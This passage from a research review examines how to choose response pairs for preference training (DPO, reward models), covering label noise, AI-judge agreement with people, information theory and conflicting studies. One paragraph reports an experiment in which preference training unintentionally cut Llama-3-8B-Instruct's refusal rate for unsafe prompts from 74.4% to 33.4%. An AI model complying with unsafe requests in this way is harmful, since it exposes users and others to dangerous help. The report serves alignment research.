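*DSArena* compares the preferences of AI judges and people. People chose the faster of two analyses 37.4% of the time, compared with an average of 31.1% for the three AI judges. The judges and people differed most over the number of figures and pages in the reports. They differed by only 2.9 points on word count, so newer judges may differ from people in ways that controlling for length wouldn't fix. These differences also affected the rankings of the data analysis systems, and the rankings based on AI labels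 had only a weak to moderate correlation with the one based on human votes.

Using several AI judges may not solve the problem if they share preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking (75.3%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.9%) did alone. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would have matched about 75% of the time even if the third judge had guessed at random. With 100 samples, the shortfall could be chance, but it would be expected if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

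Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar pattern in small models on their HH-RLHF pairs. They treated the response that was more predictable to a model as its preference, instead of asking it to choose. Most pairs of models had a weighted kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed less with people than people agreed with each other. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with size, so larger models may agree with people more.

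Consistency is still useful evidence when the quality gap is large. Brocai and Becker compared each judge's ranking of the texts with the human ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs with the largest gaps correlated at 0.90 with how well the rankings matched, compared with only 0.25 for the pairs with the smallest gaps. But they used human ratings to identify the large gaps, and a developer choosing pairs by embedding distance doesn't have those ratings.

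Systematic errors are especially harmful on pairs with a large quality gap. Brocai and Becker point out that under Bradley–Terry, reversing a label changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the gap. A wrong label on a pair with a gap of 2.2 therefore lowers the log-likelihood under the true scores 5.5 times as much as one on a pair with a gap of 0.4. In their simulations, each AI judge agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but the rankings were much worse when the judges' errors were concentrated on pairs with large gaps.

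## Does training on dissimilar pairs give better models?

Developers buy labels to train models, so a rule for choosing pairs is useful only if it produces a better model from the same number of labels. Fewer label errors should help, but the choice of pairs also determines which differences between responses the model is trained on, and it can learn the wrong ones.

### REAL's training experiments

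Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They first fine-tuned each model on preferred responses to get a reference model. They then ran DPO for one pass through the pairs chosen by each of their rules.

The models were evaluated on reward margin and win rate. The reward margin is the preferred response's implicit DPO reward minus the rejected response's, averaged over test pairs. The win rate is the share of 100 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the reference model's.

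On the Reddit data, SHP2, each rule supplied about 11,000 training pairs. The table shows the reward margins.

| Model | Hard | Random | Easy | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Pythia | 1.88 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.54 |
| Llama 2 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.65 |

For all three models, training on easy (dissimilar) pairs gave results only 3–4% better than training on random pairs, while training on hard (similar) pairs gave results 10–34% worse. Avoiding the most similar pair therefore mattered much more than finding the most dissimilar one.

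The centroid results suggest that the most dissimilar pair isn't the best choice. With three responses, the centroid rule picks either the easy pair or the pair with the middle distance. It beat the easy rule, so the middle pairs probably trained the models better. The random rule gives a rough check, because it picks the three pairs equally often. If its margin were the average of the margins from training on each kind of pair alone, middle pairs would give 1.54, 2.48 and 3.41, all higher than the easy rule. But margins don't average exactly, since Llama 2's centroid margin is higher than both its easy margin and its estimated middle-pair margin.

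The easy rule did no better in GPT-4's judgments on SHP2. The centroid models had the highest win rate against the reference, and the easy models had the highest loss rate, higher even than the hard models'. With 100 prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

### How strong are the win rates?

On HH-RLHF, models trained on about 21,000 pairs from the dissimilar half of the data did better than models trained on about the same number from the similar half. The table shows win rates against the reference model.

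| Test | Model | Easy | Random | Hard | Easy minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Phi-1.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Harmlessness | Pythia | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Harmlessness | Llama 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | Phi-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | Pythia | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

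Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045, so the 90% margin of error for each win rate is about 0.07 (1.645 standard errors). Every lead in the table is smaller than that, and the margin for a difference between two win rates is even larger, about 0.10 if their errors are independent. The paper gives the 90% margin as 0.0074, which would make most of these leads look reliable, but the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

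The six comparisons together are somewhat more convincing. If the two rules were equally good, all six would favor easy pairs only about once in 64 tries. But the average lead is 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6, well within the range of chance. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they share a judge and the models trained on overlapping data. The easy and random sets contain different prompts, as in the relabeling test.

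These comparisons show no sign that similar pairs do harm. Hard pairs beat random ones in three of the six, but were half a point worse on average.

The researchers would have needed about 2,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.5 points for one model. Fewer prompts would probably be enough if a judge compared the easy-trained and random-trained models' answers directly, instead of comparing each model's answers with the reference model's.

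### The claimed saving in labels

Zhang and colleagues say that their method saves 28% to 65% of labeling work. They got these figures from graphs of the reward margin during training on HH-RLHF, based on how early the model trained on easy pairs reached the margin of the model trained on random pairs. If the random run used 21,000 labels and the easy run reached the same margin after 7,350, the saving would be 65%.

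These readings are coarse because the researchers measured Phi-1.5 and Pythia only once every 3,000 examples, about a seventh of the run. The crossing point could be off by as much as 14 percentage points. More importantly, the experiments show how many labels are saved in reaching a given margin, but not how many a developer would save in reaching a given quality of response.

### Why a larger margin need not mean better responses

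The margin depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose one training run raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 2. Another run lowers both, by 5 and 9 respectively. Leaving out DPO's constant, the margins are 3 and 4. The second run has the larger margin, but it makes the preferred response about 150 times less probable than before training.

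REAL's results show some signs of this. Both preferred and rejected responses ended with lower rewards after training on easy pairs than after training on hard ones. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive reward for the preferred response was a better guide to choosing a trained model than the margin.

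In an experiment from *Unintentional Unalignment*, this problem made a model less safe. Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Making the rejected refusal less probable also made the preferred one less probable, so the model complied more often.

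That is a reason to avoid some similar pairs even when every label is right. The researchers identified the harmful pairs with a score based on hidden states, which they computed with the prompt in place. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden states for the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

If both sums have the same magnitude, the score equals −‖S⁺‖² times the embedding distance, so a small distance gives a high score. But a longer rejected response also raises the score. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is −0.10‖S⁺‖² when the magnitudes are equal and +0.35‖S⁺‖² when the magnitude of S⁻ is 1.5 times that of S⁺.

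Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred response. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted these drops. The researchers didn't test REAL's distance. This mechanism probably doesn't explain REAL's results, because in REAL the lower rewards came from dissimilar pairs.

### How irrelevant differences affect training

A label records which response is better, but not why. If the better response is more cheerful and has more bullet points, DPO training will reward those features too.

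*DCRM* contains two clear examples. In the first, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to prefer every answer from Gemma-2-9B to every answer from the weaker Mistral-7B. The model began using more emojis and bold text, as Gemma did. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-corrected win rate rose slightly. In the second, they trained Llama 2 7B to prefer human solutions to school math problems over its own solutions. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it often wrote repetitive sentences full of meaningless calculations.

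Irrelevant differences between responses can affect training more when they are larger. Suppose a model scores responses by correctness and number of emojis, with both weights starting at zero. In the first step of DPO training, each pair changes the weights in proportion to the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's features. Say the preferred response is always one unit more correct, and has more emojis in 60% of pairs and fewer in 40%. If the responses differ by one emoji, the average change to the emoji weight is proportional to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of the change to the correctness weight. If they differ by three emojis, it is three fifths.

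If emojis had no connection with the label, their effects on the model would cancel out over many pairs. Irrelevant differences therefore do the most harm when they are systematic, such as when the preferred responses mostly come from one model and the rejected ones from another. Dissimilar pairs may do less harm when a developer samples all the responses from one model.

### Evidence for smaller differences

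*DCRM* measures how much of the difference between two responses is useful. Its formula is

(σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the reward margin according to a separate reward model, not the DPO margin used in REAL, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The last term, p, is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Like the ratio in the moderate utility model, the formula divides a gap in value by a distance.

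For example, pairs of Llama 2's own responses had an average reward margin of 0.0282, an edit distance of 427 and a log-probability difference of 32.48. A pair with these values scores 0.00705 / 460.48, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. For pairs of one Gemma and one Mistral response, the averages were 0.0203, 542 and 226.47. A pair with those values scores about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than half as much.

The researchers trained models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average edit distance, log-probability difference and reward margin with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlations were −0.51, −0.55 and +0.43, respectively. The full ratio had a correlation of 0.59 on AlpacaEval and weaker correlations of 0.49 and 0.20 on two other benchmarks.

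The negative correlations with distance partly reflect which models wrote the responses, so they are weaker evidence against REAL than they seem. Datasets that paired two different models had larger distances and also systematic differences in style, such as Gemma's use of emojis.

A better test keeps the source of the responses the same. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from each source and selected the pair with the highest ratio, a method they call best-of-N². The table compares this with selecting the pair with the largest reward margin from the same responses. The figures are length-corrected win rates against a version of GPT-4, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

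| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest reward margin | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
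| Gemma 2B | Mistral | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Llama 3 and Mistral | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The ratio did at least as well in all nine comparisons and 1.8 points better on average. Pairs chosen by the ratio usually had a slightly smaller reward margin and a much smaller distance. For Llama 3.2's own responses, the average edit distance fell from 434 to 356 tokens and the reward margin fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

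Pairing similar responses helped little without a difference in quality. When the researchers ignored the reward margin and selected the closest pair of Llama 2's responses, the win rate was only 14.8%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, found a larger benefit from small differences. They used 32,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected responses in two datasets. GPT-4-turbo produced the preferred responses, improving each answer with as few changes as possible for one dataset and writing a new answer for the other. The edit distance between preferred and rejected responses averaged 1,108 characters for the revisions and 1,607 for the new answers.

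DPO training on the revisions raised the best score on a benchmark of hard questions by 0.55 points, while training on the new answers lowered it by 5 points. With another objective, which explicitly makes preferred responses more probable, the revisions raised the score by 7.65 points and the new answers lowered it by 1.7. The reward curves during training looked very similar for the two datasets, which is another sign that margins are a poor guide to quality. However, the researchers didn't check whether the revised and new answers were equally good, so a difference in quality could explain part of the result.

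### Can both results be right?

Dissimilar pairs could reduce errors in human labels, but they could also give the model more irrelevant differences to learn. The labels in *DCRM* came from a reward model, so its experiments could show the harm from irrelevant differences but not any reduction in human error. REAL used human labels from HH-RLHF, and perhaps 29% of them were wrong, so reducing errors could help more there.

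In the emoji example, if a fraction ε of labels is wrong at random, the average push toward correctness is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and so is the push toward emojis. If choosing dissimilar pairs cut errors from 29% to 25%, this factor would rise from 0.42 to 0.50, and a developer could learn the same thing from about a third fewer labels. Collecting more labels can also make up for random errors, but it can't correct a systematic preference for emojis.

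This explanation fits HH-RLHF better than SHP2. The filtered SHP2 labels probably contained few errors, but hard pairs still gave by far the lowest margins there. Very similar responses may give the model too little to learn from, which would also explain why selecting the closest pair worked so badly in *DCRM*. In both studies, the closest pairs were poor training data. The results differ mainly on whether more distance helps once a pair contains a useful difference.

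Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, came closest to repeating REAL's test independently. They trained reward models on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 and on random samples of the same size, using four public datasets that included HH-RLHF. Choosing dissimilar pairs made little difference for models with at least a billion parameters, but often helped a 350-million-parameter model, smaller than any in REAL. The experiment doesn't refute REAL, because it used reward models and a different embedding, but if dissimilar pairs had a large and general benefit, it should probably have appeared here.

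Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, which suggests that removing a few label errors might not help much. But guessing gets half the pairs right, so these percentages make the models look more robust than they are. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would score only about 55% if it kept 79% of that accuracy.

### Varying distance at a fixed quality

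Most recent experiments on pair choice vary the quality of the responses, so they can't isolate the effect of dissimilarity. Examples include *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating it by using computer programs, whose quality is easier to check.

The preferred response was always a correct program written by GPT-4o. For the rejected response, a model wrote eight programs, and the researchers chose among the incorrect ones in three ways: favoring programs less probable under the reference model, favoring more probable ones, or choosing at random. They kept a problem only if the three chosen programs passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens.

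Training on less probable programs gave the best results, whichever model supplied the programs. In the comparison with the largest difference, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 63.1% of new problems after training on less probable programs and 61.9% after training on more probable ones.

This seems to conflict with the −0.55 correlation in *DCRM*. The reference model had already trained on GPT-4o's programs, so it probably gave the preferred response a fairly high probability, and choosing a less probable rejected program would then widen the gap. But *DCRM*'s widest gaps came from pairing responses from different models with different styles, while Cai and colleagues changed only which program they took from the same model. When style and quality are better controlled, more distance may help even when every label is correct.

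Dissimilarity helped only up to a point. When the researchers replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length, the three larger models did about as well as if they had trained on the correct programs alone. Incorrect programs written for a different problem worked better than gibberish. To be useful, a rejected response apparently has to differ enough from the chosen one but still resemble an attempt at the task. That fits REAL's centroid result, although probability under a model isn't the same as embedding distance.

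Some developers already limit irrelevant differences between paired responses. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt and paired the ones that an AI judge scored highest and lowest. They then dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For helpfulness data, they also required the judge's scores to differ by at least 2 points.

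None of these experiments varies embedding distance and label error separately. Researchers could do this with MultiPref, which has four human labels per pair. They could train models on similar and dissimilar pairs with matched quality gaps, first using one person's label per pair and then using the majority label. If dissimilar pairs help by preventing label errors, their advantage should shrink with majority labels. If irrelevant differences also harm training, dissimilar pairs might then do worse than similar ones.

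## Is it better to label clear cases or close ones?

Zhang and colleagues choose dissimilar pairs to avoid ambiguous ones. Under the statistical theory of experiments, ambiguous pairs are often the better choice, because a label that is hard to predict can change a model more. If nearly everyone prefers the same response, a developer can guess the label in advance and learns little by paying for it.

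### How much can a model learn from one label?

Statisticians answer this with Fisher information. The more information a set of labels carries, the more precisely a developer can estimate a reward model's weights. Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula for a simple reward model, which represents each response as a vector of features φ and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. Under Bradley–Terry, one label contributes

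I = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The outer product Δφ Δφᵀ is a matrix that contains the product of every two entries of Δφ, so doubling the difference between the responses quadruples it.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the feature differences are the same, one label on an evenly split pair gives as much information as about 2.8 labels on a pair with p = 0.9. In this theory, the ideal pair therefore consists of two responses with very different features but nearly equal value.

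Suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy and warmth, and one response in a pair is three units more accurate while the other is three units warmer. If people choose each about half the time, the developer learns that the two features matter about equally. If one response is far better on both, nearly everyone will choose it, and the developer learns little from the labels about which feature matters more.

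But a larger feature difference usually comes with a larger quality gap. If responses differ in only one feature, with a weight of 1, the information is x²p(1 − p), where x is the quality gap. This is 0.04 for a close pair with p = 0.6 and 0.43 for a clear pair with p = 0.9, so the clear pair is about 11 times as informative. The information peaks at about p = 0.92.

Close pairs are more informative only when the responses differ a lot and still nearly tie, so each must be better in some ways. Shubatt and Yang's participants got these tradeoffs wrong most often when comparing phone plans. The information formula does not account for that difficulty.

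### What happens when raters make mistakes?

Suppose a rater's label is flipped at random with probability ε. The chance of a label for the first response becomes q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the factor p(1 − p) becomes

(1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / [q(1 − q)].

The numerator is the square of how fast q changes with the quality gap, and the denominator is the label's variance. Without flips, the formula reduces to p(1 − p).

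| Population preference p | Labels flipped | Information factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.015 |

A guess goes against the rater's real preference half the time, so a 20% flip rate means raters guess on 40% of pairs. If raters flip 20% of labels on close pairs but only 2% on clear ones, the advantage of close pairs shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to about 1.2. If close pairs also take a quarter longer to judge, the developer gains nothing per hour of labeling by choosing them.

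The result depends on raters making most of their errors on close pairs. If they flip 20% of labels on both kinds of pair, the close pair is about six times as informative, because a few wrong labels on a clear pair can hide how strongly people prefer one response. The 20% and 2% error rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows how often labels flip and allows for it in training. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't allow for flips, so for a pair with p = 0.9 and 20% flips, it will fit a preference of 0.74 and a quality gap of about 1.0 instead of 2.2.

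Who labels the pair also matters. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which each rater has a number β that multiplies the quality gap, so raters with a higher β follow the scores more closely. For two responses with equal scores, doubling β from 1 to 2 quadruples the information factor, from 0.25 to 1. For a pair with p = 0.9, it lowers the factor from 0.09 to about 0.05, because the label becomes almost certain. A developer with a few very careful raters should therefore give them the close pairs, unless those pairs are close because people have different tastes.

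Some response pairs may differ too little for even careful raters to see. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) reports that such pairs are common in standard benchmarks and that forcing a choice on them can add a lot of noise. If raters can't detect a gap below 0.2, for example, they will guess on a gap of 0.05 just as they would on a gap of 0.15, so their labels can't be used to tell the two gaps apart. The paper's solution is to let labelers declare a tie and to include ties in the training objective, since a tie is evidence that the two scores should be close.

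### Unclear to people or unclear to the model?

Active selection uses a model's current predictions to decide which pairs to label next. When the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, people may be evenly split, or the model may not have learned yet that nearly everyone prefers one of them.

The most useful pairs to label are often those where people largely agree but the model is unsure which response they prefer. Suppose a model considers it equally likely that 95% of people prefer A and that 95% prefer B. One label then provides 0.71 bits of information about people's preferences, out of a maximum of 1. If the model is instead certain that people are evenly split, a label provides none.

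An early result favored labeling close pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a Llama-3-8B model write eight responses to each prompt, which gave 28 possible pairs. The model had already been through one round of DPO, so they could calculate its implicit reward for each response. For each prompt, they labeled either the pair with the smallest difference in implicit reward, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. After another round of DPO, the smallest differences gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2 and the largest gave the worst. Over three further rounds, the model trained on small differences kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs eventually got worse.

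Yang and colleagues selected pairs of responses with similar implicit rewards under the model they were training, but people might not have found those pairs close. The labels came from PairRM, a reward model. The trained model's implicit rewards matched PairRM's choice on about 55% of the small-difference pairs and 63% of the large-difference pairs. The model was barely better than chance on the small-difference pairs, so it had a lot to learn from their labels, but it also often failed to predict PairRM's choice on the large-difference pairs.

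PairRM will also normally label a slight difference the same way every time, whereas human raters might split 55–45. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs are harder for people to label and that they didn't include this difficulty in the cost.

### Labeling the pairs that remain unsettled

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, developed a better rule than choosing the smallest predicted gap. They want a reward model that identifies the preferred response in every pair. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the quality gap and stop labeling once the interval excludes zero, because they then know which response is better. Their greedy algorithm labels the pair with the largest value of

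margin of error − |estimated gap|.

Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. Methods designed only to reduce uncertainty would label the first pair because its interval is wider. The greedy algorithm labels the second, because its interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 and includes zero, so either response could be better. The first pair's interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so we already know which response is better.

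In theory, the greedy algorithm can need far fewer labels. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that each depend on a different feature, so labeling one pair gives no information about the others. One pair has a small gap of ε, and the rest have gaps of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a method that considers only interval width needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy algorithm needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

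They tested the greedy algorithm on HH-RLHF, training a linear reward model on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They revealed existing human labels in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. The greedy algorithm predicted held-out labels more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. The reward models were also used to choose the best of eight new responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models gave the greedy algorithm's choices higher scores on average, although some of the differences could have been due to chance.

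This is better evidence for human labeling than Yang and colleagues' experiment, because the labels contained real human errors. But it doesn't show that developers should label only the closest pairs. A method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly on HH-RLHF. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it did much worse than every other method, because it used most of its labels on hard pairs that involved nearly the same features.

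The goal of ordering every pair correctly is also a reason to label close pairs. Under this goal, ranking two almost equally good responses in the wrong order counts as much as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one, even though it does little harm to users. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions and not just find the best response. They leave open how much this improves the final language model.

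### Evidence for large quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs and reached a very different conclusion. For each prompt, the researchers collected responses from 30 models. A group of small reward models predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. The researchers then chose a pair, had an AI judge label it, and updated the reward models before choosing the next batch.

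DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs with a large gap between the two responses. DRTS twice draws a plausible score for each response from the range of predictions, then pairs the highest-scoring response from one draw with the lowest-scoring response from the other. DeltaUCB uses optimistic estimates to find the pair in which one response could beat the other by the most. InfoMax instead picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option through repeated comparisons.

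The table shows the improvement over the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The DPO column averages four tests of math, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The last column is the accuracy of a separately trained reward model on RewardBench 2.

| Method | Responses judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
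| Best of four and a random other | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large model and small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB gave more than twice the DPO improvement of random pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs also beat models trained on 60,000 random ones. These differences are much larger than the minimums Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant (0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models).

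More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge decides which response is better. The lead was 0.182 there, compared with 0.087 on truthfulness, 0.031 on math and 0.022 on following instructions. Human judges might not see as large an improvement.

The best DPO average came from a method that uses no labels. It pairs a response from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B and assumes that the larger model's response is better. For training a reward model, though, the method worked far worse than choosing pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. A reward model can learn to recognize the larger model's style, which won't help it compare two responses from other models. The method also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training objectives.

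None of the nine methods deliberately chose the closest pair, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues. InfoMax comes nearest, because for the same uncertainty about the gap, the winner is less certain when the gap is small. It was among the worst methods for DPO but did slightly better than random pairs for reward models.

### Is the gap important, or the better response?

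Choosing pairs with large gaps in quality also tends to select very good responses, since one response in each pair has to be much better than the other. DPO might benefit mainly from having these better examples to imitate.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates these effects. The researchers used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then built datasets that differed in the quality of the preferred response and the size of the gap. The table shows the effect on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

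| Change to the training pairs | Effect on win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Better preferred responses, with similar gaps | +7.1 to +8.7 |
| Larger gaps, with preferred responses of roughly similar quality | +3.0 to +4.6 |
| Larger gaps, with identical preferred responses | +0.8 to +1.4 |

The middle row probably overstates the effect of the gap, because the preferred responses in the large-gap datasets were also somewhat better. When the researchers changed only the rejected responses, the effect nearly disappeared.

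Another of their experiments gave a similar result. When they paired the best available response with the worst, the win rate was 36.5%. It fell to 33.6% when they made the rejected responses much better, and to 25.8% when they instead made the preferred responses much worse.

There is a mathematical reason for this. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives a response y a probability proportional to

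(π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β) · π_ref(y).

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities that y appears as a preferred or a rejected response, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is the DPO constant. Training makes very good responses more probable only if the data contains them as preferred responses. Replacing a bad rejected response with a worse one changes the ratio mostly for responses the model should rarely produce anyway.

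But good responses aren't enough without a gap in quality between them. DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best responses, and Melikidze and colleagues confirmed that they did. Both still gave worse DPO results than random pairs, because they often compared two strong answers. This also follows from the formula, since if the same responses are preferred and rejected equally often, the ratio is 1 and the model doesn't change.

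The two results are consistent if DPO needs a gap of a certain size but gains little from a larger one. Even the small gaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* averaged more than 1.3 points. If the reward model's scores follow Bradley–Terry, a gap of 1.3 corresponds to a p of about 0.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that are nearly tied.

### Is random selection good enough?

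Active selection has to beat random selection by enough to justify the extra computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes new responses throughout training. The active method first chose prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The researchers tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection took about 20 times as long as random selection per cycle of labeling and training.

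That ratio would matter less to a developer who buys human labels. In these experiments, an AI model supplied the labels almost immediately, so computation took up most of the time in each cycle. If people need a week to label a batch, a few extra hours of computation add little to the total.

The active method did have one benefit. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities. With one judge, random selection lowered the model's average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. With active selection, the score barely changed and the standard deviation was 0.4. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

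This is evidence against one kind of active selection, but it doesn't test close pairs. As in Yang and colleagues' study, choosing the pairs with the largest differences in *implicit* reward didn't beat random selection.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies measure closeness differently, train different kinds of models and start from different responses.

| Study | Source of responses | Source of labels | What was trained | Best choice |
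|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One model | Reward model | DPO | Small difference in implicit reward |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs | People | Reward model | Pairs with no settled winner |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models | AI judge | DPO and reward models | Large predicted quality gap |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | The model in training | AI judges | DPO | No consistent difference |

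Part of the conflict is only apparent, because an implicit reward is not an independent estimate of quality. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards and separate reward models often give contradictory assessments of the same data, and proposed a measure that combines them. For example, a reward model may score one response much higher than the other while their implicit rewards under the model in training are still similar. Selecting for small implicit reward differences and selecting for large quality gaps would both favor this pair, which is good to train on because the model has something clear to learn.

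*Less is More* (2025) also combined both kinds of reward, but selected pairs with a large difference. With only 10% of the UltraFeedback dataset, it improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3% to 8%. The researchers wanted to avoid noisy pairs, which is partly the problem REAL addressed, but they used estimates of quality instead of embedding distance.

Whether clear or close pairs are better also depends on what the labels are for. A reward model has to compare many kinds of responses, some of them nearly equal, so it benefits from varied and uncertain comparisons. DPO directly makes some responses more probable and others less, so a label that prefers one of two equally good answers makes the other less probable for no good reason. This may be why InfoMax worked reasonably well for reward models but poorly for DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that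 difficult pairs can destabilize training with preference losses such as DPO's but still contain useful information for a different objective.

How much a selection rule can gain over random pairs depends on the candidate responses. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the better of two random responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is 2.04 above. A perfect rule would therefore improve the preferred response by about 1.5 standard deviations. That is a large improvement when the responses come from 30 models of very different ability, but it may be small when they all come from the same model. This difference could explain why random selection was a weak baseline for Melikidze and colleagues and a strong one in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

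Rater noise is the hardest difference to assess, because all the DPO experiments in the table used AI labels. People probably make more mistakes on close pairs than PairRM does, so Yang and colleagues' method would probably work less well with human raters. Large-gap methods should lose less, if people agree with the AI about which gaps are large. Researchers could test this by applying both kinds of method to the same responses and buying the same number of hours of human labeling for each.

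Some developers avoid close pairs altogether. For helpfulness data, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, required the 2-point minimum gap described earlier and a score above 6 out of 10 for the better response. This ensures that the preferred response is fairly good and clearly better than the other, at least according to the AI judge. The final datasets contain 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one, including safety data selected with lower thresholds.

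Scoring every response is affordable because the judge is an AI model. A developer who wants human labels could use the same scores to choose a pair, then ask people which response is better. The judge's scores would still determine which pairs people see, and people might be evenly split between two responses that the judge scores 8 and 4.

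## Does pair choice change what we learn about the population?

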